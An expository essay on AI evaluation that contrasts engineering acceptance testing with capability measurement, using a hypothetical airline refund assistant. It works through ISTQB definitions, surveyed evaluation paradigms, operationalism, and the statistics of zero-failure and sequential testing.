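# Engineering acceptance testing as an alternative to AI evaluation as measurement science

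## What is an acceptance test, and how does it differ from measuring a capability?

Acceptance testing means checking, before a product goes into use, whether it meets conditions that a buyer, manufacturer or regulator set in advance. Engineers test machined parts, batches of chemicals, satellites and software this way, and the result is a decision to accept or reject the product.

Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is broader than acceptance testing. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines it as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems and their effects on society, to inform decisions about their use. People who work on evaluation disagree about what those decisions require. Some engineers take the acceptance-testing view that evaluators need only check that a system meets its specification in the setting where people will use it. Measurement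 researchers tend towards the measurement view that an evaluation must validly measure well-defined concepts or capabilities, in a way that allows comparison between systems.

For example, an airline might want to put an assistant built on a large language model on its website to answer passengers' questions about refunds. The airline's refund policy excludes some cases, such as a passenger who misses a flight on the cheapest fare, and the assistant must never promise a refund in those cases.

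### Specifications, criteria and context of use

An acceptance test is a test by which someone decides whether a system meets stated criteria and may go into use. Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which writes the syllabuses and glossary behind a widely used certificate for software testers. Version 3.1 of its *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines acceptance testing as formal testing against user needs, requirements and business processes. Its purpose is to find out whether a system satisfies its acceptance criteria and to let a user, customer or other authorised party decide whether to accept it. The board later shortened the entry and dropped the criteria. The glossary's 2019 release notes describe acceptance testing as a test level that focuses on "determining whether to accept the system". The longer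 definition is more useful for AI, because much of the argument is about where the criteria come from.

A specification describes what a system should do and how to tell whether it has done it. ISTQB adds that it should ideally be complete, precise and verifiable. For the refund assistant, the specification would be the refund policy, an instruction to promise nothing beyond it, and a rule for deciding when a reply counts as a promise. The airline has to settle that rule before anyone starts counting promises, because readers may disagree about whether a reply like "You should be able to get your money back" is a promise or a guess.

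Testers also need a source of correct answers, called a test oracle. Under the same glossary, the oracle can be an existing system, a user manual or one person's expert knowledge, but not the code of the program under test. The airline's oracle would be the text of the policy, with an experienced claims clerk for unusual cases.

An acceptance criterion is a stated condition, with a pass mark, that the system must meet. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2019), which covers only acceptance testing, describes such criteria as measurable statements that are either true or false. They specify what the system must achieve, but not how. "The assistant makes a wrong promise in under 1% of conversations" qualifies if the airline has defined which conversations count and what a wrong promise is. "The assistant handles refund questions well" does not, because testers would have to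 guess what the airline meant, and ISTQB warns that such assumptions can lead to invalid tests.

The 1% criterion is weaker than "never" because no number of conversations without a failure can establish "never". The first of seven principles in ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the board's introductory syllabus, is that testing can reveal defects but cannot prove that none exist. So the airline keeps "never" as its requirement and uses a failure rate it can accept as its criterion. Choosing that rate is a commercial and legal judgement that cannot be derived from test results.

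Testers derive test cases from the criterion to set out how to check it. Test cases commonly follow the pattern "given a situation, when a user does something, then a certain result follows." One case for the assistant might be "given a passenger with a non-refundable ticket who missed the flight, when the passenger asks for a refund, then the assistant does not promise one." A conventional program will normally give the same answer every time, but a language model may vary its wording and may be right on one run and wrong on the next, which is why the criterion specifies a rate.

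The remaining term, context of use, means the task, users, inputs and surroundings for which testers test a system and the customer accepts it. The airline might accept its assistant for passengers writing in English, through the website, under the current policy, with a clerk on hand for complaints. The pass covers those conditions, and it is a separate question whether it is also evidence of how the assistant would perform with Spanish-speaking passengers or under next year's policy.

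### Verification, validation and qualification

Software testers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which checks whether it meets the needs of users and other stakeholders in its operational environment. ISTQB calls it a misconception that testing is only verification.

The refund assistant could pass verification but fail validation. Suppose it answers every question about refunds by telling the passenger to ring the call centre. It meets the criterion because it never makes a wrong promise, but it is useless. Or suppose the airline's policy document is two years old. The assistant may follow it exactly and still mislead passengers. Verification would miss both faults, because the first lies in the airline's criterion and the second in its policy document.

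ISTQB defines five test levels, from testing single components up to acceptance testing. Acceptance testing focuses on validation and readiness for deployment, and ideally the intended users carry it out. Its forms include contractual and regulatory acceptance testing. The regulatory form most resembles conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets the requirements of a law or standard.

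AI engineers use the term "acceptance testing" for a mixture of verification and validation. They verify a system when they compare an assistant's replies with a refund policy. They validate it when they use test conversations of the kind real passengers have and ask whether the criteria were the right ones. The acceptance-testing view needs both, because testers who only compare replies with a document show only that the system fits the document. The claim that the system is fit for its purpose then depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the document.

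The board also distinguishes a model from the product around it. The release notes to ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2022) define machine-learning model testing as a separate test level, which concerns a model's ability to meet required performance criteria. A language model might do well by itself, but the airline's assistant might still fail once the airline has added its instructions, its policy documents and a chat window that cuts off long messages.

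Hardware engineers use "acceptance" in a narrower sense. In spaceflight, a manufacturer first qualifies a design by formally proving that it meets every requirement of the specification, with a margin that allows for manufacturing tolerances, wear over the specified lifetime and faults. This proof may rely on analysis as well as tests. Acceptance comes afterwards and shows that each individual unit, such as a particular satellite, has no workmanship defects and reaches its preset performance. Engineers accepting the tenth unit rely on the earlier qualification and do not prove the design again.

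AI acceptance testing resembles the qualification of a design far more than the acceptance of individual units. Copies of a model are identical files, so there is no workmanship to inspect in each copy, and a test of one is for most purposes a test of them all. The airline wants to know whether the design works. The term "acceptance test", borrowed from hardware, can therefore mislead. A light acceptance test is reasonable for hardware because extensive qualification came first. A language model usually hasn't been through such qualification, so its acceptance test has to serve both purposes, without the margins and largely without the design analysis that a spacecraft engineer would have.

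Acceptance tests also have to be repeated, because a new version of the model or a rewritten instruction is in effect a new design. After a change, software testers do regression testing, which means rerunning tests to confirm that the change has done no harm elsewhere. ISTQB notes that the harm may appear in other components or connected systems, and that regression testing may extend to the environment. The airline therefore has to repeat the refund tests even when the change concerned baggage.

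### A score and the ability behind it

A latent quantity is a property that evaluators infer from behaviour rather than observe directly, such as reasoning ability or the number of faults left in a program. Burden and colleagues use this idea in their account of evaluation methods, where they divide measurement into observations and constructs. A system's percentage score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is an observation. If an evaluator concludes from the score that the system has low arithmetic capability, that capability is a construct, an underlying factor meant to explain the score.

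The simplest statistical model of such an inference, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, shows how far apart the two can be. It gives a system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A system answers about 80% of the questions correctly when its ability is 1.4 units above their difficulty. The same system answers 50% correctly when the difficulty equals its ability, so its score drops by 30 points even though its ability has not changed. To estimate the ability, θ, from a score, an evaluator needs estimates of how hard the questions are, usually from the answers of many systems or people. The evaluator also has to assume that all the answers reflect a single ability. If that assumption is false, the calculation still produces a number that means little.

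The construct validity of a capability score is the degree to which the test measures the concept the score is named after. For example, an arithmetic test written in difficult English may mostly measure reading. Measurement researchers have developed a four-level framework for getting from a broad concept to an individual score, and many of their objections to acceptance testing concern steps they think it skips.

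To support the claim that the refund assistant makes wrong promises in under 1% of conversations, the airline needs a suitable set of conversations, a rule for identifying a wrong promise, and a count. Supporting the claim that the assistant has good policy reasoning requires defining policy reasoning, designing tasks that call for it and little else, and showing that the results fit the pattern expected if a single ability produced them.

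Neither claim implies the other. An assistant can keep its error rate down by working through the exclusions correctly, but also by looking up the fare in a table, by refusing to discuss refunds, or because a filter deletes any reply that contains a promise. The airline that only wants to avoid wrong promises has no reason to care which of these explains the low error rate, so long as the assistant also meets its other criteria. Conversely, an assistant that reasons very well about policies will fail the test if the airline has loaded the wrong policy.

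The claim about reasoning would be more useful if it held, because it would give some reason to expect the assistant to handle baggage rules or another airline's refunds. The claim about promises gives little reason to expect either. But an acceptance criterion still faces the problem of construct validity, since two people may disagree about whether the same reply contains a "wrong promise". The problem is smaller, though, because the concept is narrow enough for the airline and its testers to agree on how to apply it in most cases.

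### How much AI evaluation is of each kind

To map the field, Burden and colleagues collected more than 125 papers, aiming for variety rather than completeness and favouring the previous five years. They annotated each paper along eleven dimensions. Three concern the goals of an evaluation, such as whether the evaluators were interested in performance, safety or cost. Five concern methods, including the distinction between observations and constructs and the source of the tasks, which can be real operation, a sample representative of real use, or deliberate design. The last three concern the identity, discipline and motivation of the people involved. A paper could receive several values on one dimension. When the researchers plotted the papers by how much their annotations overlapped, the papers formed clusters corresponding to six paradigms, meaning groups of studies with similar methods,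 goals and assumptions.

| Paradigm | Papers | Typical measurement | Typical motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 | Observed | Comparing systems |
| Exploratory | 18 | Observed | Understanding |
| Construct-oriented | 15 | Latent | Understanding |
| Evals (mostly safety tests) | 13 | Observed | Assurance or understanding |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | 10 | Observed | Assurance |
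| Real-world impact | 4 | Observed | Comparing systems, or people with and without AI |

The counts add up to 132 because a few papers belong to more than one paradigm. They are also rough. The researchers present the paradigms as their own attempt at a classification, concede that raters could disagree about where a paper belongs, and think benchmarking may be overrepresented.

Like acceptance testing, much of the work in the table looks at behaviour without measuring hidden abilities. Only the construct-oriented work, about one paper in eight, typically models a latent quantity. Benchmarking, by far the largest group, reports observed scores. Readers often infer reasoning or coding ability from these scores, but a score alone contains no model to support that inference. According to Burden and colleagues, explicit models of constructs give results that hold up better when the test questions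 change and transfer more readily to real deployment. However, these models require strong domain expertise and detailed mathematical modelling, and they often rely on theories of human psychology that may not suit machines.

TEVV, in which evaluators look for bounds or guarantees on a system's performance under stated conditions, is the closest match to acceptance testing, but only a partial one. As the survey describes it, TEVV draws on formal software verification, appears mainly in robotics-like settings such as self-driving cars, and requires an understanding of how the system works that evaluators often lack for general-purpose AI. The airline also wants assurance but has few of the formal tools. The count of ten does not show how often engineers run acceptance tests, because the survey covers research papers and will mostly leave out companies' pre-release checks on their own products.

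An acceptance test can also use a benchmark. Burden and colleagues suggest that a company making a low-stakes product, such as a classifier for pictures of pets, would probably decide when to release it based on its performance on a benchmark of representative images. A researcher could use the same images to rank ten classifiers. Unlike the researcher, the company needs a pass mark and pictures like the ones its customers will send.

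## Why might AI evaluation need only checks of specified behaviour?

The case for acceptance testing is that when testers can observe the behaviour a decision-maker cares about, checking it is more direct and reliable than inferring it from a measured ability. An airline, for example, wants to know what its assistant will do when passengers ask about refunds, and testers can find out fairly directly by counting wrong promises. If they measured its policy reasoning instead, they would have to infer an ability from its answers on a reasoning test, then infer its behaviour on the airline's website from that ability. Each inference adds assumptions that may be false.

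People can hold this view in three versions:

- AI systems have no stable latent abilities, so there is nothing behind the scores to measure.
- AI systems may have latent abilities, but nobody needs to know them to decide whether to use a system.
- Acceptance tests are enough for some decisions, while other decisions need measurement.

Experiments could refute the claim that AI systems have no stable abilities. A single counterexample would refute the claim that no decision requires considering such abilities. A likely one is a developer's decision about how closely to guard a new model, made before anyone knows what customers will do with it. The claim that some decisions don't require considering them is much easier to defend, because it requires only cases like the airline's, where the buyer knows the use and testers can imitate it. A measurement researcher could accept that claim.

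### Whether AI systems have stable abilities

Some of the best evidence for doubting that language models have stable abilities comes from researchers who want to measure those abilities better. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to giving language models tests designed for people, such as intelligence tests and personality questionnaires. Psychologists calibrate such a test on a particular population by collecting answers from a sample and checking that the answers vary together as their theory of the trait predicts. Outside that population, the test still produces a score, but the score may not measure the trait.

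Scores on personality questionnaires can easily mislead. Answers commonly run from 1 to 5, and agreement raises the trait score on some questions and lowers it on others. A model that answers 4 to every question scores 4 on the first kind and 2 on the second, which averages 3 if there are equally many of each. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look like a typical person even if it had ignored every question.

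Comparisons between models are uncertain too. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam-style questions, including 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry. If evaluators average over all the questions, a developer can raise a model's score by training it further on law, but it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence had risen. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but this may reflect little more than their size and the amount of training data.

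Sühr and colleagues suggest that some human traits may be ill-defined for language models, and they call for new tests of traits specific to AI. Their evidence is that human tests have not established which abilities these systems have. An engineer could go further and argue that language models have no stable abilities at all, but would then have to show that purpose-built tests fail as well, for example because no way of grouping tasks helps predict how a model will do on new tasks from the same group.

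### The generic vehicle

Safety engineers have a more practical objection to general capability scores. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the use of these scores to justify putting foundation models, which developers train for many tasks, into military and other safety-critical systems. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation.

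Khlaaf and Myers West start from the engineering meaning of safety, which is preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in hazardous ways. What counts as a hazard depends on those surroundings. A mistranslation in a holiday app is a nuisance, but in an intercepted message it could help put someone on a list of targets. They conclude that nobody can assess safety in the abstract, and that trying to cover every context at once would make the task intractable.

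Engineers in safety-critical fields therefore work from the requirements of a particular application. They write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined operating environment. Military testers try a new technology in war games, simulations and finally live-force operations before soldiers rely on it, and they keep testing it after deployment.

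Khlaaf and Myers West then describe type certification in aviation, in which a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. They say no standard procedure exists for approving a "generic" vehicle, because the requirements and the accepted risk vary with the operating environment. They liken a foundation model with good scores on puzzles and miscellaneous tasks to the generic vehicle. Nobody has tied those tasks to the requirements of command and control, intelligence gathering or target acquisition, so the scores cannot show that a system built on the model is fit for any of these missions.

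Khlaaf and Myers West make the same complaint about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Without a context, the testers cannot judge the harm. They would prefer boundary testing, in which engineers look for failures by feeding a system unusual inputs at the edge of its specified conditions.

The analogy is strong when applied to approval, because aviation regulators do not certify vehicles for all purposes, as a regulator would if it certified "the model" for every use. It is weaker when applied to evidence, because a specific approval can rest partly on general evidence. Aircraft engineers use the measured strength of an alloy in many designs, even though a regulator approves each design separately. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves use general evidence when they cite foundation models' poor accuracy in Arabic as a reason not to use them on intercepted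 communications in Gaza. A general test can evidently count against a system's fitness for a mission, even if it cannot establish that the system is fit.

They also claim that deep neural networks, the technology behind foundation models, cannot solve tasks outside their training data. This is a sweeping claim about capability, but the argument from type certification does not depend on it, because a model that handled new problems well would still need tests against the mission's requirements.

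Khlaaf and Myers West support a limited version of the acceptance-testing view. They argue that tests against application-specific requirements are necessary in defence and safety-critical uses, but they do not claim that such tests are sufficient. They also want hazard analysis and numerical limits on risk, from which engineers would derive pass marks. They do not deny that models have latent abilities, and accept that capability evaluations can be useful when evaluators adapt systematic safety thinking to them.

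### Safety and the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply the argument from context mainly to misuse. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a document. The harm lies in the document, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. To make the model refuse every such request, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails. Disinformation raises the same difficulty. They cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did, so a propagandist could make good use of a model that wrote only accurate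 summaries.

The refund assistant has a harmless version of this problem. "We will refund your ticket" may be the right answer at one airline and a costly mistake at another, so a tester who has only the language model, and no airline's policy, cannot tell whether the model makes wrong promises.

Narayanan and Kapoor think their claim applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and they accept that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader's comment, because a model cannot detect whether the person in the image has consented. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding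 either are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, much of this disagreement may be about how many there are.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish the safety of a model from what people can do with it. A model's ability to write a persuasive email may be much the same in many contexts, but the harm depends on who sends the email and what is attached. They want red teams to investigate such abilities, partly to give early warning if AI becomes able to automate a complex cyberattack, from scanning social media profiles to concealing the traces. Testers cannot specify the context of use for that test as an airline can, because they don't know what attackers plan to do. So Narayanan and Kapoor also hold the version of the view that covers only some decisions. They support checks in context for most questions about safety, and evidence about capabilities for preparing defences.

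### Specialised and general systems

How much these two kinds of evidence differ depends partly on how general the system is. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, distinguished task-oriented evaluation, in which testers check how well a system performs the task it was built for, from ability-oriented evaluation, in which they look for signs of what it can do or learn. He recommended task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones.

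For a task-oriented evaluation, testers define a set of problems M, a performance measure R and a weight p(μ) for each problem μ. The average performance of a system π is then

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)],

where the sum runs over all the problems in M. E stands for the expected value, the average over repeated runs. The formula contains no term for ability. Testers choose M, R and p, and they estimate everything else from behaviour.

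Those choices affect which systems pass. Suppose that 95% of refund conversations are routine and the assistant makes a wrong promise in 0.2% of them, while the other 5% concern missed flights and it makes a wrong promise in 12% of those. Its average rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 12% = 0.79%, which meets the airline's criterion of under 1%. Hernández-Orallo also describes a worst-case measure, which is the system's lowest expected performance on any problem in M. If the airline treats routine questions and missed flights as two problems and applies its criterion to the worse one, the assistant fails with a rate of 12%. The airline can't decide which measure to use from these calculations alone.

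Checks of specified behaviour suit specialised systems because designers can often make these systems perform well without giving them anything like general intelligence. Hernández-Orallo suggests that it was the research team behind Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, with the help of a powerful machine. A buyer who only wants to play chess can check how well Deep Blue plays and ignore what else it might be able to do.

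Testers cannot write down M in advance for a general system, because its users will bring problems that nobody has listed. Ability-oriented evaluation is meant for this situation. Hernández-Orallo discusses adapting cognitive tests designed for humans and animals. He also discusses deriving problems and their difficulty from the mathematics of computation, so that testers can be sure what they are testing. He allows for a gradual transition between the two approaches, using classes of tasks that range from specific to general.

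The refund assistant is specialised, although the language model inside it is general, so the airline can evaluate the assistant by its task. The model's developer may sell the same model to hospitals, banks and games studios, and cannot evaluate it by every customer's task. Hernández-Orallo's distinction therefore supports the acceptance-testing view for the airline's decision but counts against it for many of the developer's decisions. He does not treat measurement as optional even for specialised systems, and he blames some of the weaknesses of AI evaluation on a failure to see it as a measurement process.

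### Bridgman's operationalism

In 1927, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman declared that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations, so scientists should not look for a concept behind their measurements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts. He had produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and because every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, he had to invent new ways to measure them. People measure the length of a table with a ruler, but they measure the distance to the moon by timing a light signal there and back. Bridgman considered these to be, strictly, two concepts that share a name.

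Someone who applied this doctrine to AI could say that "refund reliability" means the result of the airline's test, which would leave no construct behind the result to argue about. But if an operation defines a concept, every new operation defines a new concept. *Operationism again* traces this objection to L. J. Russell in 1928. If the airline added Spanish conversations to its test, it would be testing for something new and could not say whether the assistant had become more reliable since the previous year. The philosopher Carl Hempel feared that this would fragment science into endless concepts of length and temperature. Donald Gillies pointed out that asking whether a measurement method is valid would also be pointless, because a method that defines its own concept is automatically valid.

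Bridgman's partial reply was that scientists may keep one name for two operations if both give the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both can be used. The airline could likewise run its old and new tests on the same questions and see whether the results agree. Bridgman considered such agreement only a practical reason for keeping the name, and remained sceptical that it showed there was really one concept. In the 1950s psychologists adopted "convergent" operationism, using several operations for one concept. Uljana Feest interprets their definitions as provisional statements of which observations they took as signs of the thing they were studying.

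The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also defends operationalism as a careful way to extend concepts into new territory. The 18th-century potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure kiln temperatures that would vaporise the mercury in a thermometer. He made a scale from the shrinkage of pieces of clay and later converted it to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, which he could compare with both scales. The conversion gave 21,877°F for his air furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected to some of Wedgwood's results using only what chemists already knew about fires and silver crucibles. He argued that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat, and that the fuel and draught needed to melt it were inconsistent with the enormous rise in temperature that Wedgwood's figures implied.

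An airline can criticise its own test in the same way. If the assistant passes and complaints about refunds then double, the airline has reason to doubt the test even if it has no better one. But this reasoning assumes that the test can be wrong, which a strict operationalist must deny. The replies to the objection therefore defend only a weaker form of operationalism. The airline loses little by accepting this form, because its policy determines what counts as a wrong promise, regardless of the test result. A developer who defines reasoning as a score on one benchmark has no comparable document that defines reasoning independently of the score.

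### Criterion-referenced testing

Educational testing offers a closer parallel to acceptance testing. In the early 1960s the psychologist Robert Glaser proposed criterion-referenced tests, which teachers use to find out what a pupil can do, regardless of how other pupils have done. A teacher cannot tell from a pupil's rank in class whether the pupil can do long division.

Glaser assumed a continuum of knowledge that runs from no proficiency to perfect performance, as the passages quoted in Glass's *Standards and Criteria* (1976) show, so he did not reject latent quantities. By "criterion" he meant the behaviour that defines each point on the continuum. The emphasis on pass marks came largely from Robert Mager, who in 1962 urged teachers to state a minimum acceptable performance, such as solving seven simple linear equations in thirty minutes. James Popham combined Glaser's terms with Mager's,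 and by the mid-1970s many educators took "criterion" to mean the pass mark. Criterion-referenced testing is therefore a precedent for judging performance against a stated standard, but it does not support the claim that scores reflect no latent quantity.

Glass thought the pass marks were arbitrary. He had met specialists who required two-thirds, 70% or 90% of answers to be correct without considering how hard the questions were. In one second-grade reading test, 56% of pupils picked out the word "firm" when an examiner read it aloud, and 88% picked out "girl", although both questions tested the same spelling pattern. A pass mark of eight out of ten would be much harder to reach on questions like "firm" than on questions like "girl".

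The airline can answer part of this objection by deriving its 1% limit from the losses it is willing to bear. That gives it a reason for the number, which Glass's specialists did not have. The difficulty of the questions remains a problem, because almost any assistant would pass a test of simple questions about refundable tickets.

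## What does passing an acceptance test show?

Suppose the airline has a set of conversations that includes hard questions about missed flights, and a limit of 1% on wrong promises. It still has to decide how many conversations to test and how many wrong promises to tolerate among them, and what a pass shows depends on both numbers.

### The zero-failure rule

The simplest test allows no failures. If the assistant makes a wrong promise in a proportion p of conversations, it gets through one conversation safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent conversations with probability (1 − p)^n. The airline wants an assistant at or above the limit to have at most a small chance, α, of passing. It therefore needs

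(1 − p)^n ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

With α at 5% and p at 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the airline needs 299 conversations without a wrong promise. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. The number is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so a limit ten times stricter needs a test about ten times as long.

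Engineers call 1 − α, here 95%, the confidence level. It means that an assistant with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that an assistant that passes has a 95% probability of having a failure rate below 1%. Suppose there are 100 assistants on the market, 90 with a failure rate of 1% and ten with a rate of 0.1%. On average, between four and five of the 90 would pass and about seven of the ten, so more than a third of the assistants that passed would be unacceptable.

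### The buyer's risk and the maker's risk

The buyer's risk is the chance that an unacceptable product passes, and the maker's risk is the chance that an acceptable product fails. The zero-failure rule limits only the buyer's risk.

Suppose the assistant's true rate of wrong promises is 0.2%, a fifth of the maximum the airline allows. Its chance of getting through 299 conversations without one is 0.998^299, or about 55%, so it fails the test about 45% of the time. To reduce that risk to 5%, the assistant's rate would have to be about 0.017%, or one wrong promise in 5,800 conversations.

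A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer to the supplier. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report on automated cars for the research organisation RAND, give the general formula. If the test allows k failures, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i),

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k. The airline can choose k and then find the smallest n that keeps the buyer's risk at 5% for a true rate of 1%.

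| Wrong promises allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 0.2% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 45% |
| 1 | 473 | 24% |
| 2 | 628 | 13% |
| 4 | 913 | 4% |

All four tests protect the airline equally well against an assistant with a rate of 1%. The supplier would much prefer the last one and might offer to pay for the 614 extra conversations.

Testers can save some of that effort by checking after each conversation whether they can stop, using a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. They calculate how probable the results so far would be if the rate of wrong promises were 0.2%, and divide that by how probable they would be if it were 1%. Each safe conversation multiplies the ratio by about 1.008, and each wrong promise divides it by 5. They accept the assistant when the ratio reaches 19 and reject it when the ratio falls to 1/19,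 which keeps both risks at about 5%.

The testers accept an assistant after 366 conversations if it makes no wrong promises, and each wrong promise delays acceptance by about 200 more. If the second wrong promise comes within the first 36 conversations, they reject the assistant at once. An assistant with a true rate of 0.2% needs fewer than 600 conversations on average, compared with 913 for the fixed test, although an unlucky run can last longer than the fixed test.

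Wald's testers can stop early because they fixed their stopping rule beforehand. The buyer has no such protection when a supplier repeats the 299-conversation test until the assistant passes. An unchanged assistant with a failure rate of 1% has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

### The operational profile

These calculations assume that testers draw conversations at random from the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. They also assume that the person or program marking the conversations catches every wrong promise.

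The assistant in the earlier example has an overall rate of 0.79%, averaged over routine conversations, where the rate is 0.2%, and those about missed flights, where it is 12%. If missed flights rise from 5% of conversations to 7%, perhaps because of a rail strike, the overall rate becomes 0.93 × 0.2% + 0.07 × 12% = 1.03%. The assistant then no longer meets the airline's criterion, even though it has not changed.

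A pass is also weak evidence about any one kind of conversation. A test of 299 conversations at the original frequencies contains about 15 on missed flights. If none of those 15 contains a wrong promise, the airline can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate for missed flights is below 18%. An airline that cares about missed flights in particular has to test them separately and in larger numbers.

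Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about conventional programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They write that people speak loosely of a program's reliability but mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system may be far more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers at the time could not use their statistical models to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because they didn't know how to describe the stress that an environment puts on software.

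Correlated trials weaken the evidence even when the profile is right. Suppose testers write 30 questions and reword each one ten times to make 300 conversations. If the assistant always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the test contains only 30 independent trials. A perfect result then shows that the failure rate is below 9.5%, whereas 300 independent conversations would show that it is below 1%.

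In practice the correlation will usually be partial. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 conversations count as about 107 independent ones, enough to support a limit of about 2.8%. This is only a rough guide when testers have seen no failures, because they have no data to estimate ρ from.

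Hostile users pose a different problem because they look for failures on purpose. Suppose an odd phrase always makes the assistant promise a refund, and it turns up by chance in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 299 conversations has a 0.3% chance of including it. If a passenger then posts the phrase online and 2% of passengers start using it, the failure rate rises by almost two percentage points. The test result was correct for the old profile, and a larger random sample from that profile would probably have missed the phrase too. Finding it requires testers who search as an attacker would.

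### Limits for very high reliability

In some systems, even one failure in a million uses would be too many. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA worked out what testing aircraft control software would involve. They used a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures.

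To observe a single failure at that rate, engineers would have to run one copy of the system for an average of 1.14 million years. Ten copies would take about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that stopping after one failure leaves both the buyer's and the maker's risk extremely large, so a satisfactory test would take even longer. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures seen while programmers remove faults, do not shorten the test enough to make it practical.

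Butler and Finelli found one exception, for programs that rarely receive inputs. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so ten hours of flight contain hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. A program that receives one input a day has far fewer. If each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could check that program against the same requirement in about 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli considered this estimate optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and testers have to decide whether each answer is correct.

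The airline has some of the same advantage in testing its refund assistant, since it can generate thousands of replies overnight. Finding fresh, realistic questions and checking the replies for wrong promises would probably take more time.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure is likely to keep running. They assumed that failures occur at random at a constant but unknown rate λ, and started from a belief that gives every value of λ equal weight. After t₀ hours without failure, Bayes' theorem changes that belief to the probability density t₀·e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours at a given rate is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the possible rates gives

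P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Its chance of running for a further ten times that long is 1 in 11. Engineers would need to observe a billion hours without failure before the program had an even chance of running for another billion.

The same reasoning works for conversations. If the airline initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n safe conversations the chance that the next m are also safe is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). An assistant that has passed the 299-conversation test therefore has about a 0.3% chance of making no wrong promises in a year of 100,000 conversations, so the airline should plan for complaints.

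Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting belief is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. But if the observer starts with a more optimistic belief, most of the final confidence has to come from that belief rather than from the test. In one of their examples, an observer sees 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test began.

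That confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as a simple design or a good record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini thought this evidence could support only slightly stronger claims for complex software. Civil aviation guidelines set no numerical failure rate for software and relied on good development practice, which the two researchers thought gave far less assurance than was needed. Under British nuclear industry guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to provide separate protection.

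The airline could take the second approach by sending every conversation about a missed flight to a clerk. It would not then need to show that the assistant handles those conversations almost perfectly.

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to automated cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

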